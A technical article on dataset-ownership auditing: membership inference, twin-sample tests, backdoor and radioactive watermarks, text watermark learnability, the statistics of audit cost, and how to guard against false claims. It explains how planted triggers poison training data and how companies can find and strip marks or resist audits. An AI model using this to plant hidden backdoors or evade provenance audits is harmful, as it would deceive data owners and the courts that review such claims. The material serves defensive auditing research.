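Membership inference requires no work before release, but the owner needs extra models later. For the classic version, Shao and colleagues trained ten shadow models, whose outputs are used to train another classifier to recognize training samples. A newer method, Rapid, uses four reference models to estimate how hard each picture is, so that it doesn't mistake an easy picture for a training sample.

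If one bird classifier takes six hours to train on the photographers' only graphics card, four reference models take a day, ten shadow models take two and a half days, and CertDW's 100 models take 25 days. That is feasible for a bird classifier, but training even one copy of a large language model would cost far more than most owners could pay.

Using more models doesn't guarantee a better audit. In DATABench, Rapid used fewer models than the classic method but showed a much wider gap between data that the audited model had trained on and data that it hadn't. Rapid's average scores were 0.66 and 0.22, compared with 0.62 and 0.54 for the classic method. Both methods were tested in favourable conditions, because Shao and colleagues assumed that the owner trains its models with the same architecture as the company.

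Du and colleagues tried a less demanding design. They split CIFAR-10 in half, trained one model on each half, and used 1,000 pictures from each half to train a very small network to tell the halves apart. Audits based on distances to the decision boundary were right 82% of the time, and two kinds based on the model's outputs were right 72% and 76% of the time. Audits based on marks were right 81% to 97% of the time in the same experiments.

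### Data that the owner can't publish

Shao and colleagues also set aside 15% of the training pictures as the owner's unpublished comparison data. For an archive of 50,000 photographs, honest users would never receive 7,500 of them. A twin-sample audit avoids this loss because it publishes one of the two versions of every photograph.

Comparison data can also become unusable for later audits. To use a hidden picture, the owner has to send it to the company's service, and the company may keep it and train its next model on it. The picture then no longer shows how a model responds to data it wasn't trained on. An owner who expects to audit the same company every year needs a new set each time, or has to use only part of the set in each audit.

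### What the queries cost

A backdoor audit such as DVBW can be very cheap. The 100 pairs in the earlier example need 200 queries, which would cost 30 cents at $1.50 per 1,000 images, the price Huang and colleagues took from Google's image-recognition service.

Their own twin-sample audit needs many more queries. They sent 16 random crops of each version to get a steadier score, so a test of $Q$ pairs takes $2 \times 16 \times Q$ queries. The table shows what it took on average to detect use when 10% of the training data was marked. In the "most information" columns, the model returned confidence scores and the owner knew the correct labels. In the "least information" columns, the model returned only a label and the owner didn't know the correct one.

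| Dataset | Pairs, most information | Queries | Price | Pairs, least information | Queries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1,100 | 35,200 | $53 | 2,325 | 74,400 | $112 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 95 | 3,040 | $5 | 300 | 9,600 | $14 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 140 | 4,480 | $7 | 670 | 21,440 | $32 |

These prices are for catching a company that used the data. The procedure stops early only when it makes an accusation, so auditing an innocent company means querying its model on every pair. With 5,000 pairs, that takes 160,000 queries and costs $240. The owner can stop sooner if an accusation has become unlikely, without raising the risk of a false one.

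A company can also raise the price of an audit by adding carefully chosen noise to its model's confidence scores. When Huang and colleagues did this to a CIFAR-100 model, the audit still detected that the data had been used in all 20 trials, but it needed about 785 pairs instead of 95, and the price rose from $5 to $38.

### How many samples does a verdict need?

The number of samples depends on how strong the evidence from each one is and how sure the owner wants to be. Suppose each sample gives a number with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its average is 0 if the company didn't use the data and $\delta\sigma$ if it did, so $\delta$ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. With $n$ independent samples and an average result $\bar x$, the owner computes

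$$Z = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar x}{\sigma}$$

For an innocent company, $Z$ follows a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. For a guilty one, the curve has the same shape but its centre is at $\delta\sqrt{n}$. Let $z_\alpha$ be the value that the innocent curve exceeds with probability $\alpha$. An owner who accuses whenever $Z > z_\alpha$ has a false positive rate of $\alpha$. To miss at most a share $\beta$ of guilty companies, the centre of the guilty curve must lie at least $z_\beta$ above that threshold:

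$$\delta\sqrt{n} \ge z_\alpha + z_\beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{\delta}\right)^2$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, a true positive rate of 90% ($z_\beta = 1.28$) and a false positive rate of 0.1% ($z_\alpha = 3.09$), $n$ is $(4.37/0.1)^2$, or about 1,900.

| False positive rate | $\delta = 0.05$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,400 | 860 | 34 |
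| 0.1% | 7,600 | 1,900 | 76 |
| 0.005% | 10,700 | 2,700 | 107 |
| One in a million | 14,600 | 3,600 | 146 |

Lowering the false accusation rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million takes less than twice as many samples, while detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many. An owner with a reasonably strong signal can therefore use a very strict threshold, but a weak signal is hard to detect even with a lenient one.

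For twin pairs, $\delta = 0.1$ means that the published version wins 55% of the time. With 16 crops of each version, queries cost about $92 for 1,900 pairs and $175 for 3,600, so a thousandfold reduction in false accusations costs only $83 more. But the owner must already have published 3,600 marked pictures, about 7% of the bird archive. Sending more crops of the same picture makes that pair's score less noisy but doesn't create another pair.

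An owner with only 50 pairs can't compensate for the small sample by spending more money. At a 5% false positive rate, the published version would have to win in about 71% of pairs for the owner to catch 90% of guilty companies. This helps explain why *Anonymity Unveiled* reports poor results for the twin-sample audit with 0.1% of the data marked.

The average effect per pair also shrinks if the company used only some of the marked pictures. If it used half, the effect halves and the owner needs four times as many pairs. With the least information, Huang and colleagues detected use in all 20 trials when the trainer used at least 70% of the published CIFAR-10 pictures or 40% of the CIFAR-100 pictures.

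### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

The formula requires a value for $\delta$, which the owner rarely knows in advance. If the guess is too high, the audit will probably miss real use, and if it is too low, the owner makes more queries than it needs. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026), which covers tests of whether an algorithm is as private as its makers promise, reports that experimenters, to be safe, often use samples a hundred times larger than necessary.

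With an ordinary test, checking the p-value from time to time and stopping once it is low enough raises the false positive rate. An owner who checks ten times at equal intervals and accuses as soon as the p-value falls below 5% will accuse about 17% of innocent companies. If the owner never ran out of samples and kept checking, it would eventually accuse all of them.

A *sequential test* allows for this. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. Suppose the owner is testing twin pairs and expects the published version to win 55% of them if the company used the data. The owner starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.1 (0.55/0.5) after each win and by 0.9 (0.45/0.5) after each loss. The owner accuses the company if the score reaches 1,000 and drops the case if it falls to 0.1.

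For an innocent company, wins and losses are equally likely, so each pair leaves the average score at 1. The score therefore has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however often the owner checks it, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above 1. The same argument in reverse shows that the owner drops at most 10% of cases in which the published version really wins 55% of the time.

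On average, this test needs about 1,200 pairs if the company is guilty and 460 if it is innocent. A test that fixes the number of pairs in advance needs 1,900 in either case. At a false accusation rate of one in a million, the averages are about 2,400 and 460, compared with 3,600 for the fixed test. An unlucky run can still need more pairs than the fixed test.

Huang and colleagues rejected Wald's test because the owner has to specify the winning rate in advance. If the published version actually wins 52% of pairs, the score above tends to fall, and the owner will usually drop a case against a guilty company. Huang and colleagues instead use confidence intervals for the total number of wins, which remain valid at every step without such a guess. An owner who stops early also reveals fewer hidden twins to the company.

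### Services that return less, or limit the number of queries

An audit usually needs more samples if the service returns only labels. When Shao and colleagues ran the twin-sample audit on CIFAR-10, it needed 17% of the samples with the model's full outputs and 86% with labels alone. For a transformer trained on part of ImageNet, the figures were 31% and 60%. Dataset inference also takes more work with labels alone, because the owner has to measure each picture's distance from the decision boundary by altering it step by step until the label changes. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which tests whether models treat groups of people equally, adapts its sequential test to the outputs that the auditor can see.

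Under a rate limit, an audit that needs more queries takes longer. If the bird service allows 1,000 queries a day, the audit in the price table that needs the fewest queries takes about three days, and the one that needs the most takes 75. The company might replace the model during those 75 days, and the owner would then be combining answers from two models, perhaps only one of which was trained on the pictures.

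Language-model services often return only text. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) designed a mark for such services in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*. They collected 20,000 generated answers per audit, though with one model 5,000 were enough for a p-value below 0.01 on each of three datasets. More queries don't always make up for missing information. They also tested an older text mark, which favours half the vocabulary, on a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters. On one dataset, the typical p-value was about $10^{-8}$ with access to the model's next-token predictions, but 0.36 from generated text alone, even with 20,000 answers.

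## Why is a mark that is easier to detect harder to hide and more damaging?

A mark is useful only if training on the marked pictures makes a model behave differently, so the model has to learn something from them that it would not have learned from the originals. Software that screens the dataset may find it too, and learning it may make the model worse at learning something useful, such as the shape of a beak. A change too slight for anything to pick up would be perfectly hidden and harmless, but the owner would have nothing to test for.

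However, the three effects don't have to grow at the same rate. The owner has the key and knows where to look, while screening software has to search everywhere. A mark may also disturb only one of the hundreds of features a classifier relies on.

### Two dials: strength and rate

A simplified example shows how these effects connect. Suppose a network describes each picture by $d$ features, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary pictures. The owner picks a secret direction and moves a share $r$ of their $n$ pictures (the marking rate) a distance $s$ along it (the strength of the mark in each picture). Suppose too that the trained model keeps only the average of its training pictures, as the simplest classifiers do for each class.

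The marks move that average by $rs$ in the secret direction. Chance alone would move the average of $n$ unmarked pictures by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any given direction. Measured in standard deviations, the owner's signal is therefore

$$z = rs\sqrt{n}$$

The damage is the extra error in the average. Chance contributes a squared error of $1/n$ in each of the $d$ directions, or $d/n$ in total, and the marks add $(rs)^2$. They increase the error by the proportion

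$$\frac{(rs)^2}{d/n} = \frac{z^2}{d}$$

Someone without the key can look for a direction in which the pictures vary unusually widely. The marks raise the variance in the secret direction from 1 to $1 + r(1-r)s^2$, which is close to $1 + rs^2$ when few pictures carry the mark.

Doubling either the strength or the rate of marking doubles the signal and quadruples the damage. Doubling the strength also quadruples the extra variance that can reveal the mark, while doubling the rate only doubles it. An owner who wants a hidden mark should therefore mark many pictures weakly instead of a few strongly. The table shows three ways to get a signal of five standard deviations from 50,000 pictures with 500 features each.

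| Pictures marked | Shift needed in each (standard deviations) | Extra variance in the secret direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 22.4 | 50% |
| 500 (1%) | 2.2 | 5% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 0.22 | 0.45% |

With this much data, a direction stands out from chance variation only if its extra variance exceeds about $\sqrt{d/n}$, or 10%. A search of this kind would find the mark in the first row but not in the other two. The mark does the same damage in all three rows, raising an already small error by 5%. In this model, a mark that is easier to detect is always more damaging and harder to hide, but both effects can be very small.

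Experiments show the same tendency when researchers change one setting and keep the rest fixed. In Ren and colleagues' tests on image generators, raising AdvWM's marking rate from 2% to 50% raised the per-sample true positive rate from 19% to 99%. It also made the generated images worse, raising the FID from 82 to 106. An example for strength comes from program code. *DuCodeMark* (2026) introduces a mark for code datasets and compares it with an older method that inserts dead code (lines that do nothing). The older method gives lower p-values, but its samples arouse suspicion far more often.

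Backdoors behave differently from the averaging model because a network learns them as a rule. Once it has learned that a white square means "magpie", more examples add little. The signal from the blended backdoor DVBW was nearly as strong with five marked pictures as with 5,000. Once the rule is learned, marking more pictures only adds damage and makes the mark easier to find. It can even weaken the signal. When the share of marked pictures rose from 1% to 10%, SleepAgent's per-sample rate fell from 69% to 27% and the classifier lost almost ten points of accuracy.

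### Eight marks and three audits without marks

Du and colleagues compared audits under ideal conditions before testing them against interference. They used eight marking settings: four targeted backdoors (a square patch or a blended pattern, each with wrong or correct labels), two untargeted backdoors, a radioactive mark and a colour shift. They also tested three audits that leave the data unchanged. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 and the network ResNet-18, which reached 91.1% accuracy without marks.

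| Audit | Audit accuracy, 1% marked | Audit accuracy, 10% marked | Change in model accuracy, 1% marked (points) | Change in model accuracy, 10% marked (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch, wrong labels | 96.0% | 96.9% | −7.2 | −7.7 |
| Blended pattern, wrong labels | 95.6% | 96.2% | −7.0 | −8.2 |
| Square patch, correct labels | 80.8% | 84.5% | −6.9 | −7.6 |
| Blended pattern, correct labels | 82.1% | 87.0% | −7.1 | −6.9 |
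| Untargeted, wrong labels | 84.5% | 88.4% | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Untargeted, correct labels | 83.2% | 84.2% | −2.3 | −5.6 |
| Radioactive mark | 93.0% | 96.0% | −5.3 | −6.9 |
| Colour shift | 91.9% | 95.2% | −25.3 | −27.1 |
| Distance to decision boundary, no mark | 82.4% | 82.4% | none | none |
| Model outputs, no mark (two versions) | 72.3%, 76.4% | 72.3%, 76.4% | none | none |

The best mark gave 96.9% audit accuracy, against 82.39% for the best audit without marks. Du and colleagues attribute the gap to the link a mark creates between a pattern and a response, which is largely independent of the data's ordinary features. But the comparison probably understates how well audits without marks work, because their classifiers judge one picture at a time. An owner who pooled 1,000 such judgements would get a much more reliable verdict than a single judgement with 82% accuracy.

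Among targeted backdoors, wrong labels gave an advantage of 9 to 15 points. Du and colleagues conclude that targeted backdoors with wrong labels are the most effective and that untargeted ones with correct labels are the best hidden. They measured effectiveness, but their claim about hiding rests on the argument that a trainer can spot and remove obviously wrong labels. Correct labels can also give a strong signal. The radioactive mark leaves labels unchanged and did almost as well as the wrong-label backdoors, though Du and colleagues note that it usually needs some access to the model's internals.

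The colour shift did the most damage. Its largest loss in the tables is 40.1 points, on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 32.73.

### Eight points or half a point?

In DWBench, Ren and colleagues tested a similar blended mark with wrong labels on the same dataset and type of network. With 10% of the pictures marked, the classifier lost 0.58 points of accuracy, compared with 8.23 in Du and colleagues' results. The two benchmarks disagree even more on the colour shift.

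| | Du and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures per training step | 32 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.1, lowered after epochs 50, 70 and 90 |
| Passes through the data | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy lost, blended mark at 1% | 7.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Accuracy lost, blended mark at 10% | 8.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Accuracy lost, colour shift at 10% | 27.1 points | 0.5 points |

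The training setup is the most likely reason. The learning rate sets how far each step changes the weights, and a high rate early in training often helps a network find patterns that hold for new pictures. A low rate from the start can leave it fitting the oddities of individual training pictures, which would make unusual pictures more harmful. The strength of the blended pattern may also have differed. The network clearly matters, because Du and colleagues found that the same mark caused a drop of 8.2 points with ResNet-18 but 2.6 with VGG-19.

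Their results suggest that the marks did not cause most of the loss. The loss was 7.0 points with 500 pictures marked (1%), and only 1.2 points more with 5,000 marked (10%). If the marks were displacing useful features, the loss should have grown much more as the rate rose. The loss at 1% was also about the same for all four targeted backdoors, whichever pattern and labels they used. Some other difference between the marked and unmarked training runs would explain this better. The extra loss from 1% to 10% is much closer in the two benchmarks, at 1.2 and 0.4 points.

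Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is an "inherent trade-off" between a model's performance and a mark's effectiveness. But in their results at a 10% marking rate, marks with stronger signals did not always do more damage. Three backdoors had per-sample true positive rates above 92% and lowered performance by between 0.6 and 1.6 points. Five other marks each reduced it by more than eight points, and three of those had weaker signals than any of the three backdoors. Ren and colleagues suspect that these five are "feature-destructive", meaning they stop the model from learning what the pictures show, and recommend work on marks that don't do this. At a 1% rate, none of the ten methods lowered performance by more than 0.8 points, and nine gave the right verdict in every run.

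The gap that Du and colleagues found between wrong and correct labels also varies by method, so hiding a mark with correct labels doesn't always weaken the signal by the same amount. DYTMark, which keeps labels correct, gave almost as strong a signal as DVBW with 1% of the pictures marked, and fell far behind only with five marked pictures.

There may still be an inherent trade-off, but comparing existing methods under one training recipe can't establish it, because a better method might produce a mark that is both easier to detect and less harmful.

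### Marking text by changing a few words

*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) has a strength dial that is easy to follow. Its designers, Huang and colleagues (a different group from the inventors of the twin-sample audit), make certain pairs of words appear together more often than they naturally would:

1. The owner lists fairly common words from the dataset and draws 250 pairs at random. These pairs are the key.
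2. For each passage that contains one word of a pair but not the other, a language model decides whether the missing word could fit without changing the meaning. It also looks for words that could go.
3. A second model makes only those edits. In one exam question, "activity" became "action by people on the planet", and "animals" became "wildlife".
4. To audit a model, the owner asks it to write thousands of questions and measures how often each pair of words appears together, compared with the original dataset.

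Suppose there are 100,000 possible pairs and 5,000 of them appear together noticeably more often in the model's output than in the original dataset. If the model never saw the marked text, about 12 or 13 of the 250 secret pairs should be among the 5,000. If there are 25, the p-value is about 0.0009. In general it is

$$p = \Pr[Z \ge X], \qquad Z \sim \text{Hypergeometric}(N, K, m)$$

where $N$ is the number of possible pairs, $K$ is the number above the threshold, $m$ is the number of secret pairs, and $X$ is how many secret pairs are above it. The false positive rate is guaranteed because the owner drew the key at random, as in other keyed audits.

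The owner can make the mark stronger by repeating steps 2 and 3. On a set of school science questions, a second round gave much stronger evidence, lowering the p-value by nearly three orders of magnitude. It also changed the questions slightly, as their similarity in meaning to the originals fell from 0.93 to 0.92, where 1 means identical. Later rounds have less left to change, so the third made about 1.2 edits per question, compared with about 3.3 in the first.

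This mark was detected more often than marks that rewrite whole passages, and it left more answers unchanged. Across four models and three datasets, it was detected at the 5% level in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 36 and 10 for the two other methods that need only generated text. On a broad set of exam questions, a language model judged that 96% of the marked questions still had the same answer, compared with 84% and 82% for rewriting. Part of the advantage comes from a stronger editing model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5, while the rewriting methods need control over each word choice and had to use a much smaller open model. The edits also sounded less natural than full rewrites on the shorter science questions, so a careful reader might be more likely to notice them.

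### Can an undetectable mark avoid the conflict?

Without the key, no efficient program can find a cryptographically undetectable mark or measure any harm from it, so such a mark seems to avoid the trade-off. But Kirchenbauer and colleagues call it an open question whether undetectability is in fundamental tension with a model's ability to learn the mark. The way these marks work partly answers that question.

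Many text marks use a *pseudorandom function*, which turns the key and the few preceding words into numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on a common version. If the language model gives word $v$ the probability $p_v$, and the function gives it a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, the marked text continues with

$$\arg\max_v \; R_v^{1/p_v}$$

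If the numbers were truly random, each word would win with exactly its original probability. The chance that $R_v^{1/p_v}$ is below some value $t$ is $t^{p_v}$, and the chance that all the other words are below $t$ is $t^{1-p_v}$, so

$$\Pr[v \text{ wins}] = \int_0^1 p_v\, t^{p_v - 1}\, t^{1 - p_v}\, dt = p_v$$

The owner can later check whether the chosen words have unusually high numbers.

Suppose a company trains a model on this text, and the owner tests the model on sequences of preceding words that never appeared in the marked data. If the model still favoured words with high numbers, it would be predicting the pseudorandom function at points it had never seen. Anyone could then distinguish the function from a truly random one by marking text with it, training a model on that text, and testing the model on new sequences. With a truly random function, the numbers for new sequences are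 independent of the training data, so the model would score no better than chance. A higher score would prove that the function was not pseudorandom. The mark can therefore survive only on sequences the model saw in training, or where it has memorised marked passages.

The argument has several conditions:

- The function must be pseudorandom even against a program as large as the training run, which a cheap shortcut might not be.
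- The test sequences must be absent from all text marked with that key, not just from the document being tested.
- The model must not have access to the key or to anything else that depends on it.
- The number of possible sequences must be large. If the mark depends on one preceding word, the model can see every case in training and learn the function as a table.

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* bases the undetectability of its watermark on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can learn a certain family of functions from noisy examples. A dataset owner, however, wants at least the company's training algorithm to be able to learn the mark.

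The conflict doesn't depend on pseudorandom functions. Suppose a mark did carry over to new text. An observer could train a model on half of the marked documents and measure how well it predicts the other half. On average, nothing can predict unmarked output better than the original language model's probabilities. But a model that had learned the mark could predict marked text better than those probabilities do, by giving the favoured words slightly more probability. If the observer could also query the original model, they would notice this improvement without the key, so the mark would not be undetectable.

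### What models learn from marked text

If the argument is right, models should learn a mark less well when it depends on more of the preceding words. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the language model Llama 2 on 640,000 marked passages, totalling 164 million tokens. They measured the mark in new 200-token passages that the trained model wrote. The first three rows of the table are for a mark that favours a key-dependent part of the vocabulary, and the next three are for the version described above. The last column is the share of three-token sequences in the marked text that repeat earlier ones.

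| Mark | Preceding tokens used | Possible sequences | Typical p-value, marked text | Typical p-value, trained model's text | Repetition in marked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured words | 0 | 1 | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ | 5% |
| Favoured words | 1 | 32,000 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 4% |
| Favoured words | 2 | 1 billion | $9 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 3% |
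| Highest number wins | 2 | 1 billion | $10^{-75}$ | $3 \times 10^{-17}$ | 34% |
| Highest number wins | 3 | $3 \times 10^{13}$ | $5 \times 10^{-73}$ | 0.006 | 14% |
| Highest number wins | 4 | $10^{18}$ | $4 \times 10^{-72}$ | 0.3 | 9% |
| None | | | | 0.5 | 3% |

With one preceding token, the model saw each possible case about 5,000 times on average. With two, there were six times as many possible cases as tokens in the training text, though common pairs still occurred often. All the marks were easy to find in the marked text, but the trained model reproduced them much less as the sequences grew longer. The last column shows the conflict with stealth. The version of the second mark that the model learned best also made the text most repetitive, because the same two tokens tended to be followed by the same token.

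In a variant where the model learned from the marked model's word probabilities, training five times as long on more data made the mark easier to detect, lowering one p-value from 0.1 to 0.012. Gu and colleagues conclude that such marks are learnable but need more data. This fits the argument too, since more data covers more sequences, but they did not test it directly by scoring familiar and unfamiliar sequences separately. The p-values are also for single passages. A typical value of 0.3 instead of 0.5 is weak evidence, but an owner could pool it over thousands of passages.

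*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that marked text leaves clear traces in models fine-tuned on it, whereas the use of unmarked text is hard to detect in the most realistic settings. According to Huang and colleagues, one of its tests scores a generated word only if the words just before it also appear in the marked text, which is where the trace should be.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a strong mark on invented documents. It multiplied the odds of a favoured word by about 55, yet it was barely detectable after one exposure and clear after eight. Detection also improved when they tested the documents in the same 4,096-token blocks that the model had trained on. With eight groups of documents and two exposures, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.997. This suggests that the model remembered particular passages, because a general preference for certain words should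 not depend so heavily on which documents are next to each other.

Sander and colleagues report that their mark passes to models trained on marked text, even though it is "distortion-free", meaning that each word keeps its original probability when averaged over keys. This need not contradict the argument, because being distortion-free is a weaker property than being undetectable. It doesn't cover what happens when the same preceding words occur again, as they often do in a large dataset. The earlier scheme that *TextSeal* improves on gives the same reply whenever anyone repeats a prompt, so an observer could notice the mark by asking twice.

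Simpler marking rules pass more easily to models trained on the marked text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) marks text from models that send each word through a few of many specialised subnetworks, by favouring certain words when particular subnetworks are active. After other models were trained on 40,000 marked passages, the detector flagged their text 79% and 81% of the time, compared with about 1% for models trained on unmarked passages. A rule like this applies to many sentences, which helps a model learn it but also gives an observer more examples of the same pattern.

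An undetectable mark is still useful if the model memorises the marked text. It then works much like a canary or a twin-sample audit. Each sample usually provides only weak evidence, and the evidence depends on repetition, so the owner needs more samples to keep the mark secret.

### Which conflicts are built in?

Information theory sets a minimum for the change that any mark has to make. Suppose an audit relies only on the mark, so a model trained on the unmarked version counts as innocent. For someone who knows the key, the marked and unmarked datasets must then differ by at least

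$$D_{\text{KL}} \ge \text{TPR} \ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} + (1 - \text{TPR}) \ln\frac{1 - \text{TPR}}{1 - \text{FPR}}$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly, on average, the marked data support the marked explanation over the unmarked one. For a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it must be at least 5.9. Spread over 50,000 pictures, that is about 0.0001 per picture, the same as shifting each one by 0.015 standard deviations in a single direction. *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors* (2025) derives the exact limit for generated text when both error rates are fixed, and shows that a mark can reach it. Some change is unavoidable, but the minimum is far too small to explain an eight-point loss of accuracy.

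The minimum applies to each key separately. Someone without the key sees an average over all possible keys, which need not differ from unmarked data at all. So in principle the owner can detect the mark while it stays hidden from everyone else, as long as the owner is content to test what the model has memorised.

| Conflict | Built in? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting use and leaving the data exactly as they were | Yes, for audits that rely on a mark, but the minimum change is tiny | Identical data would produce identical models |
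| A mark that carries over to new inputs and is hidden from every efficient program | Yes | Another program could learn the same regularity |
| A memory-based signal and very few marked samples | Largely | Each sample adds only a little evidence |
| Detection and accuracy on ordinary inputs | Mostly not | Several backdoors are easy to detect and cost about a point or less |
| Detection and correct labels | Mostly not, except at very low marking rates | DYTMark nearly matches DVBW at 1% |
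| Detection and the meaning of a text | Partly | Small edits do better than full rewrites, but extra rounds still change the meaning |

The second row is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. It rules out a mark that is hidden from all efficient programs, but a company can screen the data only with programs that exist at the time.

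## Can an owner prove the result to others without giving up the secret?

Suppose the bird photographers planted a white square in 500 pictures, tested the company's service and got a p-value of one in a billion. They sue, and the company's lawyers ask for the pattern, the list of marked pictures and the code, so that their own expert can repeat the test. A judge would probably agree, since nobody should lose a case to a test they can't inspect. But anyone who has the pattern can search a copy of the archive for it, delete the 500 pictures and train on the other 49,500. The photographers may still be able to prove their case against the existing model, but the company's next model won't carry the mark, and neither will anyone else's, because the photographers can't add a new mark to copies that people have already downloaded.

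### What the queries give away

An audit can expose the owner's secret long before a trial. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *ZeroMark* that existing marking methods assume the owner will test a model once and in private. But companies update their models, so an owner may need to audit the same service every year, and the company can log the queries. Once it finds the pattern in them, it can train the planted response out of its model or strip the pattern from later queries.

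How much an audit gives away depends on where the owner uses the key:

| Audit | What the company sees | Where the owner uses the key |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The pattern, on every marked query | In the queries |
| Canary | The real string among many decoys | In the queries |
| Twin samples | Both versions of each tested picture | In the queries |
| Text with a keyed bias in word choice | The owner's documents, or ordinary prompts | On the owner's computer, after the answers arrive |

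A company that trained on the data can find the canaries or twins in its own files and delete them before it trains again. With the text mark, the company may guess which documents the audit uses, but it learns nothing about the key. The owner can therefore repeat the text-mark audit every year and keep the key secret until somebody asks to check the calculation.

### Claims put together after the fact

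The company has good reason to ask, because the owner could be making a false claim. A *false claim* is a set of data and a key that somebody puts together after the fact so that the test gives a positive result on a model that never used the data.

The simplest false claim takes only patience. Suppose an owner who marked nothing draws 1,000 random keys, tests each one on an innocent company's model, and reports only the best, which has p = 0.001. For an innocent model, each key has a one in 1,000 chance of doing that well. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is

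$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The corrected p-value is therefore 0.63, which is no evidence. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the best key would need a p-value of about 0.00005.

A careless owner can make the same mistake in good faith. Someone who tries every combination of five patterns, four thresholds and three ways of scoring the answers has run 60 tests, and may remember only the one that worked. If the tests were independent, an innocent company would fail at least one at the 5% level 95% of the time.

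Keys are easiest to search when the queries don't depend on them, because the owner can record the model's answers once and try a million keys on them overnight. A judge can partly guard against this by checking that the published files carry the mark, but then someone has to establish what the files contained on the day of release.

More elaborate false claims exist, and Shao and colleagues found in DATABench that they fooled nearly every audit tested.

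### Sealing the key before release

An owner can rule out a later search by fixing the key in advance and being able to prove it. A *cryptographic commitment* does this without revealing the key. The owner feeds everything that defines the audit into a hash function $H$, which turns any file into a short string:

$$c = H(\text{key},\ \text{dataset},\ \text{list of marked samples},\ \text{test},\ \text{threshold},\ \text{owner's name},\ r)$$

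Here $r$ is a long random number that stops anyone from guessing the contents and checking the guess against $c$. The owner posts $c$ somewhere public that records the date, and then releases the dataset. Nobody can work back from $c$ to the key, and the owner can't find a second key that gives the same $c$. At trial the owner hands over the contents, and the court's expert recomputes $c$ from them. If a single character of the contents differs, the result won't match the posted $c$.

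The owner could still deposit 1,000 commitments and open only the best one, so a court would have to count every deposit for the dataset and multiply the p-value by that number. The deposit date also shows only when the owner fixed the key, not whether the owner drew it at random.

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that a dishonest accuser can prepare evidence that leads methods for identifying stolen models, including dataset inference, to implicate independent models. This is possible even if the rules require a time-stamped commitment before the accused model exists. At the thresholds they consider most realistic, false claims succeeded against all six methods they tested.

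Public randomness can close this gap for audits that depend on a random draw. On Monday, the owner commits to a secret seed and to every other detail of the audit, and then computes the key from the seed and Tuesday's national lottery numbers. The owner can't predict the key when making the commitment because the lottery numbers are still unknown, and the seed keeps the key secret from everyone else after they are published. The rank bound from the discussion of false accusations then holds even for a dishonest owner, because it is true for any model and any set of candidates that were fixed before the draw.

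All this takes the owner a few minutes of computing and leaves the data as useful as before, so it reduces efficiency slightly and affects no other objective. But Liu and colleagues call time-stamping a strong assumption, since it needs a trusted service or a blockchain, and they knew of no existing model with a time stamp. Time-stamping also doesn't help the owner of an archive that has been online for ten years.

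### Letting someone else run the test

A commitment stops the owner from choosing the key after the fact, but the owner still has to reveal the key to the company. The owner can avoid this by giving the key to a neutral examiner, who checks it against the commitment, runs the test and reports the result. This works best if the examiner also gets a copy of the model, since backdoor queries to the company's own service would expose the pattern. Courts already make similar arrangements. In the studios' suit against Midjourney, Midjourney's training data goes into storage that the studios' lawyers control.

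The judge can also check whether the owner's test gives false positives. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and run the test on them. If it flags those too, the judge rejects the claim. The judge should also set one threshold for all claims before seeing any of them. For a keyed mark, the judge may be able to use models released before the dataset instead of training new ones.

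The check works only with a time stamp. Without one, a dishonest owner could fit the claim to the accused model alone, and testing it on the judge's own models would not expose the fraud. Dishonest owners might also learn about the judge's models by filing repeated claims, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting claims or charging for them.

Alternatively, the examiner could choose the key before release. The owner then can't pick a convenient one, but has to involve the examiner in every release, even though few will lead to a dispute. This doesn't help with dataset inference, where the evidence comes from data the owner selected.

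The audit again becomes less efficient, and this time the loss can be large. Liu and colleagues needed 18 minutes to train one model on CIFAR-10, but no examiner could train several large language models to settle one complaint. The company also has to accept a result that its own experts can't fully check. If the court lets those experts see the key under a confidentiality order, the owner has to rely on them to keep it secret.

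An innocent company can partly protect itself against a false accusation by training its model on deliberately altered pictures. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, 94% of the accuser's test pictures got the response the accuser wanted without this training, and 33% did with it. But the training also lowered the model's accuracy from 86% to 83%, and it takes three to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

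### Testing without showing the mark

ZeroMark keeps a backdoor's pattern out of the queries. Imagine changing a heron picture little by little until the model is about to label it "magpie". If the model has learned the backdoor, the change that would tip it over fastest looks partly like the white square, because the square is a shortcut to that label. The owner can measure this direction without ever sending the square:

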